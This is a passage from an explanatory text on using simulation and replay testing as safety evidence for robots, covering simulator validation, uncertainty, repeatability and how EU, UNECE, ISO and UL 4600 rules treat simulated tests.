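The golf-cart tests were not repeatable. According to Ryan, Fetcher and Imai, the fully virtual simulator could process only about 57 seconds of data in a minute, so the delay built up. The length of the software's execution cycle also varied from test to test. The team tried to align the timestamps of the laser scanner and the object detector, but this did not completely solve the problem. They could not assume that a change to the cart's software had caused a different result, so they would have had to examine each result closely.

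When a robot's software and its simulator change at the same time, it is hard to tell which one caused a change in the results. Suppose an office robot gets new software in the same week that its developers install a new simulator version, and its longest stopping distance grows from 0.90 to 1.03 metres. The developers can separate the two effects by running the old software in the new simulator. If the longest stopping distance there is 0.96 metres, the simulator accounts for 6 centimetres of the increase and the new software for the other 7.

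Braking distance in the new simulator is 0.54 metres instead of 0.48, so the largest difference from the physical trials shrinks from 0.18 to 0.12 metres. The oracle's limit can therefore rise from 1.12 to 1.18 metres, but only for runs in the new simulator.

Developers also have to decide which differences matter. If a new version steers more smoothly, complete traces will differ in every run, so comparing only braking times and final distances, as described earlier, makes more sense. The comparison should include the runs with a working scanner, because an update could make the watchdog more sensitive and increase overblocking.

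Engineers who check only whether the oracle passes each replay can miss a gradual loss of safety margin. With the original simulator and its limit of 1.12 metres, three updates could each add 7 centimetres to the longest stop, taking it from 0.90 to 1.11 metres. Every replay would still pass, but the real robot might need 1.29 of the permitted 1.3 metres to stop. A chart of the longest stop for each release would show the trend by the second update.

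The set of replays should grow as developers find new failures. If the robot fails to stop because its scanner keeps sending empty scans, the developers can script that fault, check that the old version fails the new test, and rerun the test after every later change.

Rerunning the replays renews only part of the evidence. If a technician fits different brake pads and nobody updates the simulator, all 240 replays will still pass, because the simulated robot has the old pads.

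## What standards and regulators ask of simulation evidence

Safety rules for robots require manufacturers to verify that a machine is safe, but give little guidance on when a simulated test counts as verification. The rules for automated vehicles are much more specific. They call for evidence that the simulator is suitable for supporting the claim, and they address exact reruns separately.

### Robot rules that leave simulation open

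Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 covers most robots sold in the EU and is due to replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Manufacturers must assess the risks and keep technical documentation, including the results of calculations and tests. If an autonomous machine's safety depends on sensor data, they must also document, where appropriate, the system's limits and how they tested and validated it. The regulation has no criteria for when a simulated run counts as a test or for showing that a simulator is accurate enough.

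ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, also has no procedure for judging a simulator. Its 2025 edition covers the robots in one part and complete robot cells in the other, and both parts require verification and validation of the safety measures.

For driverless trucks in factories and warehouses, ISO 3691-4 includes physical tests of whether the truck detects a person, using test pieces in place of a body or a leg. There is less guidance for humanoid robots. In 2025 an ISO group was still drafting a standard, 25785-1, for industrial robots that must actively keep their balance. Such a robot may fall on somebody if a safety system cuts its power.

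A developer can therefore include replays in the documentation for any of these robots, but has to work out what would make them convincing.

### A safety case for a nuclear storage pond

A robot on a British nuclear site needs a safety case for the work it will do. *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (Anderson and Dennis, 2023) outlines one for a hypothetical robot boat that surveys a pond of spent reactor fuel. The Office for Nuclear Regulation and the site operator Sellafield commented on the outline, but it is not official guidance.

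The safety case must show that the risks are as low as reasonably practicable. It must also include an analysis of the hazards of the particular task and place, so a manufacturer's general replays would not be enough on their own.

Two kinds of evidence support the safety functions. "Production excellence" means showing that the developers controlled development and verification well. "Independent confidence building measures" are independent checks of the testing programme and of the final software on the hardware it will run on. Replays on an office computer could help show production excellence, but they would not be enough for the independent checks because they don't run on the boat's own computer.

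Anderson and Dennis describe two ways to prevent a collision. The simpler one surrounds the boat with whiskers that cut power to the propellers on contact. The other uses a program with explicit rules to steer the boat away from obstacles when either an image classifier or a second sensor, such as an ultrasonic one, detects them.

If each detector misses 1% of obstacles and the misses are independent, both would miss the same obstacle only 0.01% of the time. However, Anderson and Dennis consider a safety claim for the classifier infeasible at present, so the safety case could count only the second sensor and its 1% miss rate. The false alarms of both detectors would still add up and increase overblocking.

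Anderson and Dennis consider the whiskers usable now, but think the second method needs better verification tools. For example, they knew of no tool that could check timing requirements in the program's code. Their remedy is a watchdog that stops the boat if the program reacts too late. A replay could test this watchdog by deliberately delaying the program. They do not discuss how much weight simulation evidence should have.

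### The rules for automated vehicles

Before a manufacturer can sell a new type of vehicle in the EU, an authority must approve it, a step called type approval. The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* sets the rules for fully automated vehicles in three uses: transport within a predefined area, trips between fixed hubs, and automated valet parking. An amendment, *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, added requirements for valet parking but left the part on simulation unchanged.

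Manufacturers may use simulation, track tests and road tests, but approval cannot be based on simulation alone. The authority must carry out or witness a minimum set of physical tests, as far as they apply to the vehicle's operating domain. In one test, a dummy pedestrian crosses the lane at 5 kilometres per hour. Another checks that the vehicle does not brake hard for something it can safely drive over, such as a manhole lid. The authority selects the combinations of speed, target and road layout, which makes it harder to tune a vehicle to the test.

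The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the forum where governments agree on common vehicle rules. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers driver assistance systems, which help a human driver who remains responsible. Its annex on simulation closely resembles the EU text but mostly uses "should" where the EU text uses "shall".

In June 2026 the forum adopted a regulation for driverless systems, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists as UN Regulation No 185. UN News (2026) reports that the regulation requires manufacturers to ensure that virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria. The date it takes effect is less clear. Autonomous Vehicle International expected it to take effect about a month after adoption. But according to GlobalAutoRegs, UN regulations adopted in March 2026 were due to take effect on 20 October, and a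 similar interval would mean early 2027 for No 185.

According to a European Commission proposal from April 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an authority's confirmatory tests may also be virtual if they are within the scope and capability of the simulation tools. If the authority used the manufacturer's simulator, an error in it could affect both the original evidence and the check.

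UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous products, relies on a safety case instead of a fixed list of tests. Developers have to address each topic on a long list or justify leaving it out. If their safety case depends on simulation, they have to argue that the simulation is good enough for that purpose.

### What the developer has to show

The EU regulation has the most detailed binding requirements of these texts. It requires an assessment of what the simulation can do, how accurate and correct it is, what training its users need, and whether it suits the vehicle and its operating domain. This assessment determines the uses for which the authority may accept simulation results.

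The manufacturer has to describe the test's purpose, the simulation's assumptions and its known limits, and justify how far the simulation is allowed to differ from reality. The office robot's simulator, with its error of up to 18 centimetres, was adequate for the claim of 1.3 metres but would not be for a claim of 1 metre, because the real robot might need 1.08 metres.

How thorough the assessment must be depends on how serious a wrong result would be and how much the simulation influences the vehicle. A simulator that helps predict whether a robot will hit someone would need a full assessment, while one that estimates how often the robot must recharge might not.

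Before comparing the simulation with reality, the manufacturer has to check that the simulator solves its equations correctly. One way is to compare its results with an exact solution. The crude simulator described earlier gives a braking distance of 0.54 metres with time steps of 0.1 seconds, 0.51 metres with 0.05-second steps, and 0.486 metres with 0.01-second steps. The results approach the exact value of 0.48 metres as the steps get shorter, so the remaining error comes from the step size.

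The manufacturer also has to search widely for settings that make the simulation unstable or unrealistic. A thorough search could have found the thin-walled baskets that made objects fly away.

In another check, called sensitivity analysis, developers change the settings to find out which ones affect the result most. The robot with the 0.3-second watchdog needs 0.84 metres to stop. A 10% higher speed increases this by 16%, 10% weaker brakes by 6%, and a 10% longer delay by 4%. The developers should therefore be especially careful to measure the robot's speed accurately.

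The manufacturer then validates the simulation by comparing it with the real world. It may do this separately for the sensors, the vehicle and its surroundings, or for the whole system together. Suitable measurements include detection rates, positions over time and the moment braking begins.

The regulation requires the manufacturer to define and justify an accuracy limit instead of setting a general one. The authority reviews the documentation and may run physical tests. This flexibility makes sense because a parking test and a motorway test need different levels of accuracy. But a manufacturer could choose a comparison that its simulator passes easily, which makes the authority's job difficult. Given the results with the model car, an authority should also ask for case-by-case comparisons, not only overall failure rates.

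UN Regulation No 171 requires an explanation when virtual test results don't match the physical ones well enough, and it allows the assessor to ask for either set of tests to be repeated.

**Uncertainty.** The manufacturer has to estimate the uncertainty in the model's inputs, settings and structure, then calculate how much it affects the results. If necessary, it must add a safety margin, like the 18 centimetres for the office robot. It should also separate random variation from lack of knowledge. The robot's braking distance varies a little even on the same floor, and more trials would measure that variation better but not reduce it. If nobody has tested the floor by the loading bay, a few trials there would reduce the uncertainty.

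The manufacturer must store every version of the simulation tools that produced data for approval, and be able to trace each result to the version and settings that produced it. It must also document the data used for validation. All this goes into a "simulation handbook", which the manufacturer must maintain for as long as it uses the simulation.

**Staff competence.** The manufacturer must show why it trusts the people who validate the simulation and the people who run the tests. Those running the tests matter because even a good simulator gives misleading results when used outside its limits. For example, an engineer might test the office robot on a simulated wet floor when all the braking trials took place on dry floors. The manufacturer must also explain why it trusts software from other companies. The authority may not replace the manufacturer's judgement of its staff with its own,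 so this requirement depends heavily on the manufacturer's training and management.

### Repeatability as a separate requirement

The EU regulation requires repeatability separately from accuracy. If a simulation model includes randomness, the manufacturer has to measure how much its results vary and make exact reruns possible. This requirement appears with the rules on output records, well before the rules on validation, so a simulator could meet it and still fail validation.

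Random variation between runs is allowed. A manufacturer might simulate 1,000 pedestrians with random walking speeds, provided it can rerun any one of them exactly. For the pedestrian model, storing the random seed may be enough.

The rerun rule is less clear about variation that nobody put into the model, such as the differences between repeated runs in CARLA. The rules on uncertainty would require a manufacturer to account for that variation in the results, even if it argued that the rerun rule covers only models with random variables.

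The regulation doesn't specify which outputs have to match in a rerun, so a developer should state this in the handbook.

UN Regulation No 171 is weaker on this point. It recommends that random models should not rule out deterministic reruns.

| Document | Legal force | Systems covered | What it asks of simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 | EU law, due to apply from 20 January 2027 | Machinery, including most robots | No specific test of a simulator's credibility |
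| ISO 10218:2025 | Voluntary standard | Industrial robots and robot cells | No specific test of a simulator's credibility |
| European Commission, 2022/1426 | EU law, in force | Fully automated vehicles in three uses | Full credibility assessment, possible exact reruns and additional physical tests |
| UNECE, No 171 | In force; applies in the EU to vehicles fitted with such systems | Driver assistance | Similar assessment, mostly as recommendations |
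| UN Regulation No 185 | Adopted in June 2026 | Driverless systems | Strict credibility criteria for virtual tools |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary standard | Autonomous products, mainly road vehicles | An argument that the simulation suits its purpose |

### Which vehicle rules would work for robots

Most of the credibility requirements would apply to robots without changes because they don't depend on roads. A robot developer can state the simulator's purpose, check its calculations, validate it, estimate its uncertainty, store its versions, train its users and make exact reruns possible. A small company could follow the same outline in a much shorter handbook.

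The rules on reporting after approval would also transfer well to the office robot. Manufacturers must report every year on how their vehicles perform in use and show that this performance is consistent with the earlier assessment. The log of braking distances suggested earlier could serve this purpose for the robot.

The required traffic scenarios would not transfer to other kinds of robot. An office robot doesn't change lanes or pass toll stations, and a robot arm needs tests of grip and contact force that the vehicle rules don't contain. The EU regulation also treats a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service, and there is no obvious equivalent benchmark for a robot arm working beside a person.

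Another problem is that the EU defines a minimal risk condition as one in which the vehicle is stable and stopped. That definition suits the office robot in an empty corridor, but not the mine drone described earlier. Rules for robots would have to define a safe state for each machine and place.

Valet parking comes closest to mobile robotics, since the vehicle drives slowly in a limited area. In one of the tests added in 2026, the tester blocks the vehicle's path with the smallest object that the system must recognise, then removes it. The vehicle has to stop, then drive on once the object is gone. The same test would work almost unchanged for a delivery robot, and would detect a failure to stop or to continue.

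### The case for regulating through simulation

Some legal scholars want regulators to make simulation central to safety approval. They argue that detailed design rules don't suit robots, because many combinations of sensors and software can be equally safe. A short physical test, such as one standard drive, can miss most of the dangerous cases, because serious accidents are rare and a robot can react very differently to a small change in its surroundings. Manufacturers can also learn to pass a predictable test, as they did with exhaust emissions tests.

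Driving until the rare cases turn up would take too long. The Transport Systems Catapult, a British innovation centre, examined the problem in a report produced under an agreement with the Department for Transport. *Regulating and Accelerating Development of Highly Automated and Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) suggested that covering all situations would probably take billions of miles. At an average of 25 miles per hour, 100 cars driving day and night would need about 46 years for each billion.

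The report proposed starting with real sensor tests, simulated driving and a physical driving test. Later, the sensors would also be simulated so that regulators could test software updates quickly. The report said some physical testing would probably remain permanently.

Simulation could also help regulators compare rules before imposing them. They might run the same thousand encounters twice, with robots limited to 0.8 metres per second and then to 1.2, and compare the collisions and time lost under each limit. This is much harder with human drivers, who may ignore a new rule or respond to it in unexpected ways.

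These benefits depend on simulators that predict accidents reasonably well, and building them is expensive. Regulators would need large collections of scenarios, computing power and people who understand both. Many would probably have to rely on the manufacturers' own simulators, which would move the system towards self-regulation. Countries might also use different simulators and get different results.

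Sensors are particularly difficult to test in simulation because each manufacturer may use different cameras and scanners. It is easier to give every manufacturer's planning software the same simulated map of nearby objects, but this leaves out the software that has to find those objects. Such a test would have missed the model car's failures with the depth sensor.

Simulation also creates a record of what the manufacturer knew. EU product liability law has allowed manufacturers in most member states to escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. That defence is hard to use if the manufacturer's own replays show the same failure.

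The records would also show where developers traded safety for convenience. At 0.8 metres per second, the office robot needs 0.45 metres to stop instead of 0.84, but a 60-metre delivery takes 75 seconds instead of 50. If the developers simulated both speeds and chose the faster one, an injured person's lawyer could ask why saving 25 seconds was worth the extra risk. The prospect of such questions may encourage safer designs, but it could also discourage manufacturers from running or keeping tests that might reveal a problem. Regulators could counter this by specifying which simulations manufacturers must run and which results they must keep.
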